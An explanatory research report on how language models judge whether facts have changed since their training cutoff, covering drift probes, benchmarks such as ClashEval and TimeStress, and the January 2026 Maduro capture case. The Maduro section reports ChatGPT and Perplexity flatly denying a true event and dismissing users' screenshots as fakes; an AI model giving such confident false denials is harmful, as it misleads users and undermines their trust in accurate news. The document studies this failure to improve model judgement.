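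They also don't report results for each type of fact. Pennsylvania's constitution limits a governor to two consecutive terms, so Llama-2's training data was enough to predict that Wolf would leave office in January 2023, though not who would succeed him. A football coach's dismissal is rarely predictable in this way. If a probe did well on heads of government with an election due but only slightly better than chance on coaches in the same year, that would suggest that the model uses scheduled dates. Equally good results on dismissals would be a reason to suspect that the training data included text from after the cutoff.

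### Removing the signal

A signal that a probe can find in a model's activations may not affect the model's answers. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between outdated and correct answers about heads of government. They then removed this direction from the activations and checked whether the answers changed.

| Model | Answers changed | Answers tested |
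| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 0 | 300 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 10 | 237 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 258 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21 | 275 |

The models therefore seem to make little use of this direction when they answer. This does not show that they ignore drift, because the same information may also be present in other directions. The direction also differs from the one the probe learned from examples of all four types of fact.

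Adding a large amount of the direction had a clearer effect. It lowered the score each of five models gave to its outdated answer, and either left the current holder's score unchanged or raised it. But it also lowered the score of the right answer on questions the models had answered correctly. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible names rather than staleness itself.

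This competition could still reflect some anticipation of change. A model can learn a successor's name before they take office. Shapiro, for example, was already running for governor when Llama-2's training data ended, so the model may associate both men with the post without any record of the election result.

### Ranking facts that became known later

Another test of anticipation measures how plausible a model rates new facts. *PROBELM* (Yuan, Chamoun and colleagues, 2024) took facts that editors added to Wikidata after a model's training data ended and mixed each with ten less plausible alternatives. It then ranked all eleven by the probability the model assigned to their wording.

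Their example is the Brazilian footballer Marcelo, who received Spanish citizenship on 26 July 2011. The date was not scheduled, but he had played for a Spanish club since 2007, and Spanish law let Brazilians apply for citizenship after two years of residence. A model with data up to the day before could reasonably rank Spanish above Chinese as his next nationality.

Picking one of the eleven answers at random would be right 9% of the time. The best of the ten models, Pythia-2.8B, ranked the new fact first in 44% to 53% of cases, depending on the form of the question. BLOOM-7B did so in 13% to 27%. All ten models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the results show that even weak models can predict some new facts, but they don't show how well current models would do.

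The test also measures only part of the judgement about drift. The model has to pick the most plausible of eleven answers, knowing in effect that one of them is right. That corresponds to estimating the chance that a particular politician takes over given that the prime minister has changed. The test doesn't measure how well the model estimates the chance that the prime minister has changed at all.

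A fact newly added to Wikidata may also be old. Yuan and colleagues tried to remove edits that didn't reflect events by keeping only certain types of fact. But in their 2017 data, 14% of cases still concerned a person's occupation, which an editor may record years after it became true. A model could have learned those facts in training, and would then get these cases right from memory, without anticipating any change.

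Yuan and colleagues found that models did worse as the gap between their training data and the test facts grew. Some of these models had training data from after the test date, so they may have seen the answers. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that events become harder to anticipate with time.

### Confidence about future years

The idea of testing a model's expectations without knowing the outcome goes back at least to *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues trained versions of the language model T5 on news from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version on articles with the year at the start, and another on the same articles without the year.

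To test whether the models expected change, researchers took facts from 2018 that each model knew and moved the year in the question forward from 2019 to 2029. Every model became less confident in the 2018 answer as the year advanced. The version trained with dates lost confidence faster for facts that had more than one answer between 2010 and 2020 than for facts with only one, as it should.

They also wrote 86 questions about where people, events and landmarks would be in future years. The answers came from fixed lists of cities or countries, so the spread of a model's probabilities over the list showed how uncertain it was. Both versions became more uncertain about later years, especially for things that move often. A version of T5 without the news training stayed equally confident whatever the year or kind of question.

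However, Dhingra and colleagues sorted the questions only by how often the subject changes location, and one subject that moves often, the NBA All-Star Game (basketball's annual exhibition match), changes city on a known schedule. They acknowledge that a model could also be more uncertain about a question simply because more cities are possible answers.

In a larger set of questions about teams, jobs and offices, none of the versions correctly predicted the changes of 2019 and 2020. The version with dates scored 22.2 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer on those years, compared with 19.8, but only because it was better at keeping answers that had not changed. Its falling confidence reflected the general likelihood of change and did not help predict the new answer.

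### Placing past facts in time

Judging whether a term has ended requires knowing when it began. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models connect past facts with dates. Its dataset, TimeStress, covers 2,003 well-known facts that held for at least three years and have both start and end dates in Wikidata.

One test gives a model the same question and answer with two different dates. For example, it pairs "Barack Obama" with the question of who was president of the United States in 2011, and again with the same question for 1998. The model passes if it gives the answer a higher probability with the correct date. The five best of 18 models passed between 72% and 83% of these comparisons, so their probabilities at least roughly reflected when the facts held.

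Even the most consistent model, Gemma-2 27B, got every comparison right for only 6% of facts. This is a strict standard, because the average fact has 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, which allows hundreds of comparisons. A model with a 99% chance of getting each comparison right, and whose errors were independent, would get 270 comparisons all right only 7% of the time.

Even on facts where a model passed at least 95% of the comparisons, some of the remaining errors were far outside the period when the fact was true, rather than just before its start or just after its end, as one would expect. On these facts, 28% of the incorrect dates that models preferred were further from the middle of the period than its whole length, and 9% were more than three times that far. For a four-year presidency, an error that large puts the president in office more than ten years too early or too late.

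Models were also inconsistent between years, months and days. When one of the five most consistent models passed every comparison for a fact at one level of detail, such as the year, it failed at another level in 38% of cases. A model that has learned that someone was not in office in 1998 should be able to infer that the person was not in office in November 1998.

All these facts had ended before 2021, so TimeStress doesn't test expectations about change after the cutoff. But a model needs a reliable start date to work out when a fixed term ends. If it is unsure whether a president took office in 2021 or 2023, it can't tell whether a four-year term has run out by 2026. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that models linked a fact most strongly with dates within its period, and that the years in which it began or ended scored well above incorrect ones. They suggest this is because news reports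 mention those years more often. If so, models may recall the start of a well-known term more easily than the overall test results imply.

### Forecasts of scheduled events and surprises

Forecasting studies test models on events after their cutoffs, but none appears to have reported accuracy separately for scheduled events and surprises. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) comes closest, finding that accuracy varied greatly with a question's subject and wording. Adding news articles to the prompt improved forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

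A subject area can include both scheduled and unanticipated change. Politics includes elections as well as coups, so a high score for politics may only mean that most of the questions were about elections. The averages in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* don't separate the two kinds of change either, so models with poor overall scores may still have been good at predicting scheduled events.

A study that separated scheduled from unanticipated changes would have to classify each question by what was known at the cutoff, not by whether the outcome was surprising. Suppose a model gives each of 50 possible coups a 2% chance, and one of them happens. Its estimates were reasonable, and its average Brier score over all 50 is about 0.02, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. If a researcher put the coup that happened in a separate group of surprises, that group's score would be about 0.96.

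Counting right and wrong answers doesn't solve this problem. If one coup happened in 50 cases, a model that gave every coup a 2% chance and one that treated coups as impossible would both predict "no" every time and be right 49 times. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) similarly argues for scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions because future events are partly random. The drift labels of Elbadry and colleagues have the same limitation, since they record whether a post changed hands but not how likely that was.

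Randomness also makes it harder to train a model to make these estimates. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, points out that a model is right to give a die a one in six chance of landing on six, but training on a single throw that lands on six can reward it more for saying 100%. He tested the effect on arithmetic problems by treating each answer as a probability and replacing it with the result of a coin toss weighted by that probability. In one run the model learned nearly as well as with the true answers, but in another it learned little more than the format.

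Levy trained small models on the prices of 512 heavily traded questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A price reflects the traders' estimate of the probability, so it is a less noisy target than the outcome. Given short summaries of the news, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. This result shows agreement with the traders, so it is useful only to the extent that the traders are right.

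Betting markets and forecasting sites also leave out most surprises, because somebody has to write each question before the event. A sudden death or a coup appears only if people thought it worth asking about. Elections, product launches and expected resignations are much more likely to be covered. A model could therefore do well on every forecasting benchmark and still have no useful estimate of the frequency of events that nobody asks about.

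## How models respond to surprising reports

Forecasting benchmarks leave out most coups and sudden deaths, but a model in everyday use will still encounter reports of them. Researchers have studied a related problem, in which a document contradicts something the model learned in training, and some varied how surprising the contradiction was. Most of their questions concern settled facts, so the results show how models respond when a surprising document conflicts with what they learned. Reports of events after the cutoff are different because the training data contains no record of whether those events happened.

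### Wrong values, from slight to absurd

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models of that period on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document that contained an answer. Wu and colleagues altered that answer to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with a similar real name, a made-up one or a joke. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

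Models adopted the value in a document less often the further it was from their own answer. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg, 12 mg or 300 mg.

The models differed much more in how often they followed wrong documents than in how often they followed correct ones. The first column covers questions the model had answered wrongly from memory, and the second covers questions it had answered correctly.

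| Model | Followed a correct document | Followed a wrong document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 53% |

Claude Opus resisted wrong documents best, but on questions it already knew the answer to, and it wouldn't know the answer to a question about an event after its cutoff. The closest match to that situation in ClashEval is the set of 238 questions about figures in Associated Press stories from March 2024. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly from memory and 97% when given the correct article.

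Models also followed documents more often when their confidence in their own answers was lower. In the subject where this effect was strongest, a rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of following the document by about 4.5 points, and the effect was smaller for news.

Distance from the model's own answer is a poor measure of plausibility, as one ClashEval example unintentionally shows. It lists the Olympic speed-skating record for the men's 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour, presumably because the minutes were missing from the data. GPT-4o gave the same time from memory. Multiplying the time by ten moved the document's value far from GPT-4o's answer but closer to a real time, which is over twelve minutes. GPT-4o accepted both this value and one of under 20 seconds.

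Distance is an even less useful measure of surprise for news. If a football club replaces its coach, the new name is equally far from the old one whether the coach was suddenly dismissed or retired as planned. The surprise comes from the timing, which ClashEval did not vary.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied plausibility directly in *Task Matters*. A revised version of the paper includes GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. The researchers started with questions that had at least two acceptable answers and, for each model, kept those on which it consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the others. This left 177 questions for one small model and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

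They gave the model one of several passages with each question. One passage supported the model's answer, and another supported a rival answer from the original data. GPT-4o rewrote a third to contradict the model's answer in a way that clashed with common knowledge or logic. For example, if the model's answer is that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, while an implausible one is that they came from a dance party.

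In one task, Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. The table shows how often the models gave the answer they had endorsed earlier.

| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
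| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |

All six models kept their own answers much more often when the passage was implausible. Plausible passages became even more persuasive when they included a short explanation of why the rival answer was right, and Qwen2.5-14B then kept its own answer only 4.1% of the time. A false news story with a convincing background might have a similar effect.

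Plausibility had no consistent effect when the models had to answer from the passage alone. Mistral-7B gave the passage's answer more often when it was implausible (38.2%) than when it was plausible (28.5%), while Qwen2.5-14B gave it less often when it was implausible (41.6% against 70.2%). Implausibility therefore doesn't seem to reduce models' use of a passage by a fixed amount.

In another task, the model received two conflicting passages and had to report both answers. The task resembles a web search that returns an old article and a new one. Mistral-7B reported exactly the two answers for only 0.2% of the plausible conflicts and 7.9% of the implausible ones. All six models scored higher when the contradiction was implausible. Sun and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, though a conflict may be easier to notice when one side is absurd.

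Some of the effect attributed to plausibility may have other causes. The plausible answers came from real sources, so they may have been in a model's training data, making the model more likely to accept them. GPT-4o was also instructed to remove any explanation from the implausible passages it wrote, and explanations made passages more persuasive.

The implausible passages also differ from surprising news. In one, the US Navy adopts a torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed. Nothing in a model's training data rules out a coup next year in the same way. A model should reject the torpedo claim and treat a report of the coup as possibly true, but an experiment with only two levels of plausibility can't show whether it does.

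### Improbable events and impossible ones

If a model treats improbable events as impossible, it will dismiss a true report of an unanticipated change as false. Under Bayes' rule, no report can raise a probability of zero, but a reliable enough report can make an event with a prior probability of 0.2% believable.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models assign lower probabilities to impossible events than to improbable ones. They compared pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence ending in "medication". A guest is unlikely to discover a cure, and a medication can't, but "medication" fits the topic better, so a model that relies on associations between words may assign it a higher probability.

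Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and a model passed a pair if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are typical. The words in the table come from one example, but each percentage covers the whole set.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B preferred the possible one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| doctor | stamp | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% |
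| patient | stamp | 97% |
| patient | medication | 79% |
| guest | stamp | 79% |
| guest | medication | 31% |

In the hardest comparison, all 40 models scored between 17% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In Mandarin, none did better than chance. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and none of the ten Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scored above chance on this comparison at any point in training.

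Earlier work by Kauf and colleagues, first released in 2022, found that models were better at separating typical events from impossible ones than from unlikely ones. Those tests always included a typical event as one of the options, so a model could succeed just by favoring typical events. Michaelov and colleagues ruled out that strategy by comparing unlikely events with impossible ones.

Their result doesn't show that a chatbot would treat a medication that makes discoveries as possible. They tested only base models, measured sentence probabilities instead of asking questions, and covered one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living being can do. A model trained to answer questions could answer correctly if asked directly.

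But the result is a reason not to use a model's word probabilities to decide whether an event could have happened. A report that a US president has won a third term combines familiar words, though the constitution rules it out. A true report that voters have elected a comedian as president may combine less familiar words. If models also rely on association when judging news, they could assign a higher probability to the third-term report than to the true one.

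### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Donald Trump had announced the capture by a little before nine that morning, New York time, when the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. WIRED used the free, default versions, according to an extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

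The answers and most of the cutoffs below come from an account of the test in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026).

| System | Answer | Training cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to date | July 2025 (reliable to January 2025) |
| Gemini 3 | Confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources | January 2025 (stated for Gemini 3 Pro) |
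| ChatGPT | Denied the invasion and the capture | 30 September 2024 (for version 5.1) |
| Perplexity | Denied the invasion and the capture | Varies, since it uses several models |

None of the listed cutoffs was late enough to cover the raid, so differences in training data don't explain why two systems got it right. Claude had a web search tool, and Gemini cited sources it could only have found online. ChatGPT also had access to search, but it answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. It suggested that the user had seen sensational headlines or misinformation, or had confused sanctions and criminal charges with military action. Perplexity answered that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the question's premise.

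The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put WIRED's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably failed earlier because it did not search. Perplexity's spokesman told WIRED that the service had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may therefore have used less computing on it. Republic World (2026) published an informal test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same day, in which most of the four answered accurately.

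Some users went further than WIRED and showed ChatGPT screenshots of the news. They said it dismissed them as fakes or rumours, according to *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV. The article reports that the denials lasted most of the day and stopped about 24 hours later. It gives the cutoff for ChatGPT 5.2 as June 2024, while Rzeczpospolita gives 31 August 2025.

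Without a search, ChatGPT had good reason to doubt the premise but no basis for denying it. The capture was improbable, but it had a precedent. US forces invaded Panama in December 1989 and took its ruler, Manuel Noriega, into custody the following month. US prosecutors also charged Maduro with drug offences in 2020, well before the model's cutoff.

If these facts justify a prior of 1% for his capture in the fifteen months after September 2024, a question that takes the capture for granted, with a likelihood ratio of 20, raises the probability to 17%. If screenshots from known news sites bring the combined ratio to 500, the probability rises to 83%. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable choice would leave the capture possible after the question alone and make it much more likely after the screenshots. ChatGPT's lack of any record of the capture was not evidence against it.

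It is tempting to conclude that ChatGPT rejected the news because nobody had scheduled it. But there are other explanations:

- The question assumed that the event had happened, and developers train models to challenge false assumptions.
- The topic was political. Levante-EMV claims that the developers' rules make ChatGPT doubt such reports, though it gives no evidence for this.
- The model may have taken the date to be close to its cutoff, when Maduro was in fact still president.

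To separate these explanations from surprise, WIRED would have needed to ask about a comparable scheduled event, such as Chile's presidential election. José Antonio Kast won it on 14 December 2025, less than three weeks before the raid and on a date known long in advance. If ChatGPT had accepted the premise of a similarly worded question about Kast without searching, its denial of Maduro's capture would look more like a response to an unscheduled event. If it had denied both, that would suggest one of the other causes.

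One loose comparison with WIRED's test comes from *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026). On 6 January, Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the prize. The Nobel committee announces the winner every October and had chosen her in 2025, but ChatGPT made a false claim about the prize and stuck to it. A model can therefore be wrong about an event that took place on schedule. However, the winner was hard to predict, and the wording, the day and possibly the version of ChatGPT differed from those in WIRED's test.

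### A proposed test of eight conditions

ClashEval and *Task Matters* don't compare scheduled with unanticipated change, and the Maduro case alone isn't enough to make that comparison. The test described here is a proposal, and its example figures are invented unless otherwise stated.

The basic version combines two kinds of change with true and false reports from strong and weak sources, which gives eight conditions. The table shows the four kinds of report. Each would appear once as a signed news agency article and once as an anonymous post.

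| Kind of change | True report | False report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled | The real winner has taken office after an election | The runner-up has taken office after the same election |
| Unanticipated | A leader who resigned without warning has left office | A similar leader, who is still in office, has resigned |

All the events must fall after the model's cutoff, and search must be off. Experimenters should match the two kinds of change on the type of office, the country's prominence and the time since the cutoff. Otherwise a model might accept more scheduled changes only because elections in large countries are more familiar.

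If two candidates were equally likely to win and both reports have the same source, nothing in the prompt distinguishes the true report from the false one. A model that accepts true reports more often than false ones under these conditions has probably seen text from after its stated cutoff. A test of judgement therefore also needs false reports with errors a careful reader could notice, such as an election in the wrong month.

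Giving strong and weak sources equal shares of true and false reports would also make a model that sensibly trusts news agencies look gullible, because half the news agency articles would be false. Experimenters can avoid this by publishing the acceptance rate for each of the eight conditions, so that anyone can calculate an overall score using realistic error rates for each kind of source.

Experimenters should also avoid having another model grade free-text answers. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes graded an answer as wrong because it contradicted GPT-4o's own knowledge, even though the answer matched the passage. A grader with an early cutoff could make the same mistake with a correct answer about recent news. Asking the model being tested for a probability requires no grader.

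### Separating credulity from discrimination

A model can accept many true reports simply because it accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates this general credulity from the ability to tell true reports from false ones. Let H be the share of true reports that a model accepts and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

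discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

credulity = (z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The first two rows below are invented. The others apply the formulas to the rates at which two models in ClashEval followed correct and wrong documents.

| Model | H | F | Discrimination | Credulity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| Model B | 60% | 42% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% | 1.02 | 0.79 |
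| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% | 1.77 | 0.40 |

Model A and Model B distinguish true reports from false ones almost equally well. Model B looks more careful because it accepts only about half as many false reports, but it also rejects many more true ones. By contrast, Claude Opus was better than GPT-4o at separating correct documents from wrong ones, although its memory of the right answers helped.

When a change is due, its prior probability is higher, so a model needs less evidence to accept a report of it. A model that uses the schedule well should therefore accept more true reports and more false ones, which raises its credulity but leaves its discrimination about the same. If discrimination falls for scheduled changes, the model's judgments may no longer depend on the quality of the report, which would leave it vulnerable to false reports that fit the schedule.

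### A step at the election

A model might accept more scheduled changes than unanticipated ones without using their dates, for example because it has learned that prime ministers change more often than monarchs. To check this, experimenters can repeat one claim with different stated dates, some before an election and some after, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

The prime minister from the earlier examples has a hazard of 0.08 a year and faces an evenly matched election one year after the cutoff. A report with a likelihood ratio of 20 names the favourite as the new prime minister, and the favourite has a 40% chance of taking over if there is a change. The table compares a reasoner who uses the election date with one who ignores it and assumes the equivalent constant hazard of 0.253 a year.

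| Stated date | Belief, using the election date | Belief, using elapsed time only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months after the cutoff | 24% | 50% |
| The day before the election | 39% | 66% |
| The day after the result takes effect | 85% | 66% |
| 18 months after the cutoff | 85% | 74% |
| 2 years after the cutoff | 86% | 79% |

If a model uses the schedule, its estimate should jump at the election, from 39% to 85% in this example, whereas if it uses only elapsed time, its estimate should rise smoothly. If changing the stated date makes no difference, the model may be ignoring it. Experimenters should ask the model what today's date is, but a correct answer wouldn't prove that it uses the date when judging the claim.

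The source should be neither too strong nor too weak. With a likelihood ratio of 2,000, belief would already be 98% the day before the election, so it could hardly rise afterward. This is a practical concern because Jeripity Venkata found that, under one wording of the task, leading models adopted a single false sentence almost every time.

The test also needs enough claims to detect a small step in acceptance. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70%, experimenters need about 360 independent claims on each side of the election for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same claims on both sides would usually reduce that number.

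A second claim, that the prime minister has died suddenly, can serve as a control. The chance of such a death rises gradually with time and should hardly change on election day. If the model's acceptance of this claim also jumps after the election, the model may be reacting to any post-election date rather than working out what the election could have changed.

### Invented timelines

Real elections have fixed dates, so a sudden change in acceptance might reflect something else about the date, such as a new calendar year. An experimenter can avoid this problem by describing a fictional country twice, with an election in March in one version and in September in the other, and giving June as the current date in both. The claim, the names and the stated date are then identical, so any difference in acceptance must come from the election date. The tests of the drift probes lacked this control,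 so the year in the question could also explain their results.

The same method can turn a scheduled change into an unanticipated one without changing the report. Suppose the report is that Ana Ruiz replaced Tomás Vidal as governor on 4 May. In one timeline, the region held an election in April and the winner was due to take office on 4 May. In the other, Vidal had two years left in his term and no plans to leave. Because the report is the same in both, differences in wording or fame can't explain why a model treats it as true in one timeline and as doubtful in the other.

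With invented timelines, the model also can't already know the outcome. Experimenters can simulate thousands of fictional offices with known hazards and election odds, then generate reports from sources with known error rates. These settings determine the correct probability of each claim, which can be compared with the model's estimate. A sensible estimate then doesn't count as a failure just because an unlikely event happened.

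However, a model asked about a fictional country may simply calculate from the election date in the prompt, without recalling a real schedule from its training data. It may also accept the report as part of the story, as models may have done with MuLan's prompts that began "Imagine that". Results from invented timelines would therefore show what a model can do with a schedule it is given, and only real events can show whether it recalls and uses one unprompted.

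The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a good real test case for models with a training cutoff of June 2026. Experimenters could write reports that a named candidate has won a close Senate race and vary the stated date from October to December. The prompt would omit the election date, so the model would have to recall it. The model should reject a report dated October because the election hasn't happened yet. It should find the same report much more credible if it is dated after the count is over, even though it didn't learn the result in training.

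## Accepting, checking or withholding judgement

Once a model has estimated how likely a claim is, it still has to decide how to respond. Suppose a user says that Ana Ruiz has just become prime minister and wants help writing her a letter of congratulations. The model has four main options.

| Response | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | Writes the letter |
| Accept provisionally | Writes the letter and says that it can't confirm the appointment |
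| Search | Looks up who holds the office, then answers |
| Deny | Tells the user that Ruiz is not prime minister |

Provisional acceptance can be more or less cautious. If the claim is likely, a short note after the letter is enough. If the claim is unlikely, the model can withhold judgement by starting with "I cannot confirm this" and offering the letter in case the report is right.

### A rule based on costs

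Let p be the probability of the claim after the report. Let A be the cost of accepting a false claim, D the cost of denying a true one, and F the cost of an answer that leaves the user to check. S is the cost of a search, including the delay and any errors that remain afterwards. The expected costs are:

accept: (1 − p) × A

accept provisionally: F

search: S

deny: p × D

The model should choose the response with the lowest expected loss. If m is the smaller of F and S, that usually means accepting when p is above 1 − m/A and denying when p is below m/D. Between those two values, the model should search or accept provisionally, whichever has the lower expected loss.

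The table applies this to two of the earlier claims, with invented values of A = 5, D = 50, F = 1 and S = 0.9. A wrong denial does more harm than a wrong acceptance here because a user who passes on false news usually believes it already, while a denial can lead a user to stop believing something true.

| Response | The favourite has taken over after an election (85%) | A particular leader has died suddenly (4%) |
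| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 0.75 | 4.8 |
| Accept provisionally | 1 | 1 |
| Search | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deny | 42.5 | 2 |

Given these penalties, the model should accept the election claim and search for news of the death. If it can't search, it should reply that it can't confirm the death. It would accept any claim with a probability above 82% and deny any claim with a probability below 1.8%.

Changing the losses can change the best response. If the user is about to publish the letter, a wrong acceptance might carry a loss of 20. Accepting the election claim would then have an expected loss of 3, so the model should search first. If a wrong denial carried a loss of only 5, denying the death would have an expected loss of 0.2, the lowest of any response. The rule alone therefore doesn't exclude denying surprising news, and the case against doing so depends on how much harm a wrong denial does.

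### "I cannot confirm this" and "this did not happen"

A probability of 4% justifies saying "this is probably not true", but not "this did not happen", which presents the question as settled. A model that denied 25 reports, each with a 4% probability of being true, would be wrong about one of them on average.

Denying a report also helps little when the report is false. Telling the user that the model can't confirm a leader's death, and that the death would be surprising, is already a warning. A flat denial makes the warning only slightly stronger, but does much more harm if the leader has died. In its article on chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, CJR argues that confident denials risk persuading users that someone has manipulated them.

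Real shocks also prompt far more questions than rumours do. Suppose 100 users ask about each of 24 false reports, and 10,000 ask about the one true report. A model that denies all 25 is wrong about only one event, but it answers wrongly in 81% of the conversations. A question about a sudden death is therefore stronger evidence that the death happened than it seems, and the model should give it a higher likelihood ratio.

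A model without search can usually replace a denial with a dated statement, such as "she was alive when my training data ended", which is true whatever has happened since. But the date must apply to every claim in the answer. Perplexity's answer to WIRED described Maduro as still president "as of late 2025", and CJR calls it technically accurate because of that date. The same answer also denied the invasion, without limiting that denial to any date.

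A model should deny some claims, such as that the US held a presidential election in November 2027 or that a president died in 2019. It has evidence against the first from the law and against the second from its training data, in addition to knowing that such events are rare.

Withholding judgement has a drawback too. GPT-4 declined to answer most of Zhang and Choi's questions, whether or not the answers had changed. A user learns little from a caution that appears on every answer.

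### When to search without being asked

The same reasoning applies when nobody has claimed that anything changed. If a user asks who the prime minister is, the chance that the remembered name is wrong is one minus the survival probability S(t). If an outdated answer carries a penalty of 5 and a search carries a penalty of 0.9, the model should search once that chance exceeds 18%.

For the invented prime minister, that chance was 8% on the day before the election and 54% once the result took effect. The model should therefore start checking after the election, even if the user mentions neither the election nor a new leader. Without an election, the chance would take about two and a half years to reach 18%, compared with four months for a football coach with a hazard of 0.6 a year.

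If the prompt contains no date, the model can average over possible dates. For the same prime minister that average was 44%, so the model should search.

For example, a new Congress meets in January 2027 after the US midterms, and a change of majority in either chamber would replace all of that chamber's committee chairs. A model with a June 2026 cutoff could safely name a Senate committee chair from memory in autumn 2026, but should look the name up if asked later in January 2027.

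This method misses unanticipated changes. If a particular leader has a 0.2% chance of dying suddenly within a year, the expected penalty for an answer outdated by such a death is 0.01, far less than the penalty for a search. A model that searched anyway would find no such death 499 times out of 500. No practical threshold would catch these events, because nothing indicates beforehand which leader will die.

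The first sign of such a change has to come from outside the model, often from the user. A report that raises the probability from 0.2% to 4% makes a search worthwhile, given the figures in the table, and shows the model what to look up. This applies to passing remarks as well as direct questions, so a request to draft condolences for a president's family should prompt a search even though the user hasn't asked whether the president died.

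The model should word the search neutrally. If it searches for the user's exact claim, it may find only copies of the rumour that the user read. A search for who currently holds the office is more likely to return pages written by people who have never seen the rumour.

Some shock has almost certainly occurred since the cutoff, though the model can't identify it from its training data. One broader search for major news at the start of a long task takes little time and can catch some shocks that no user mentions. It would find a war or the death of a head of state, but probably not the resignation of a deputy minister.

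### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts that it uses in its Claude apps. In the version dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2026 and several instructions about later events:

- Claude should answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date.
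- For current news, such as who holds an office, it should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search.
- It should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without search.

These instructions give officeholders as an example of facts that may be outdated, but they don't mention rates of change or election dates. By the cost rule, they work well for the report of a sudden death. They are too cautious for a claim that the favourite won an election that has already taken place, because they call for the same neutral answer whether a claim is 85% or 4% likely to be true.

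A model instructed to answer like an informed person from May 2026 can still use some judgement. Such a person would know that the midterms were due in November and would expect some offices to have changed hands. A model could use that knowledge to say that a claim is likely without confirming it.

An older edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts* already included the neutral stance. Its prompts for Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 4.7 (April 2026) both instruct Claude to avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after its cutoff, and to point out that the status of elected officials may have changed.

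This evidence doesn't show what Claude does when it can search. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions apply to some chats with web search turned off. The company uses unpublished versions when search is on, and neither kind applies to Claude's API, which outside developers use to build their own products. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, adds that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions. An instruction to look up current officeholders could be in the unpublished prompts or in the tool descriptions.

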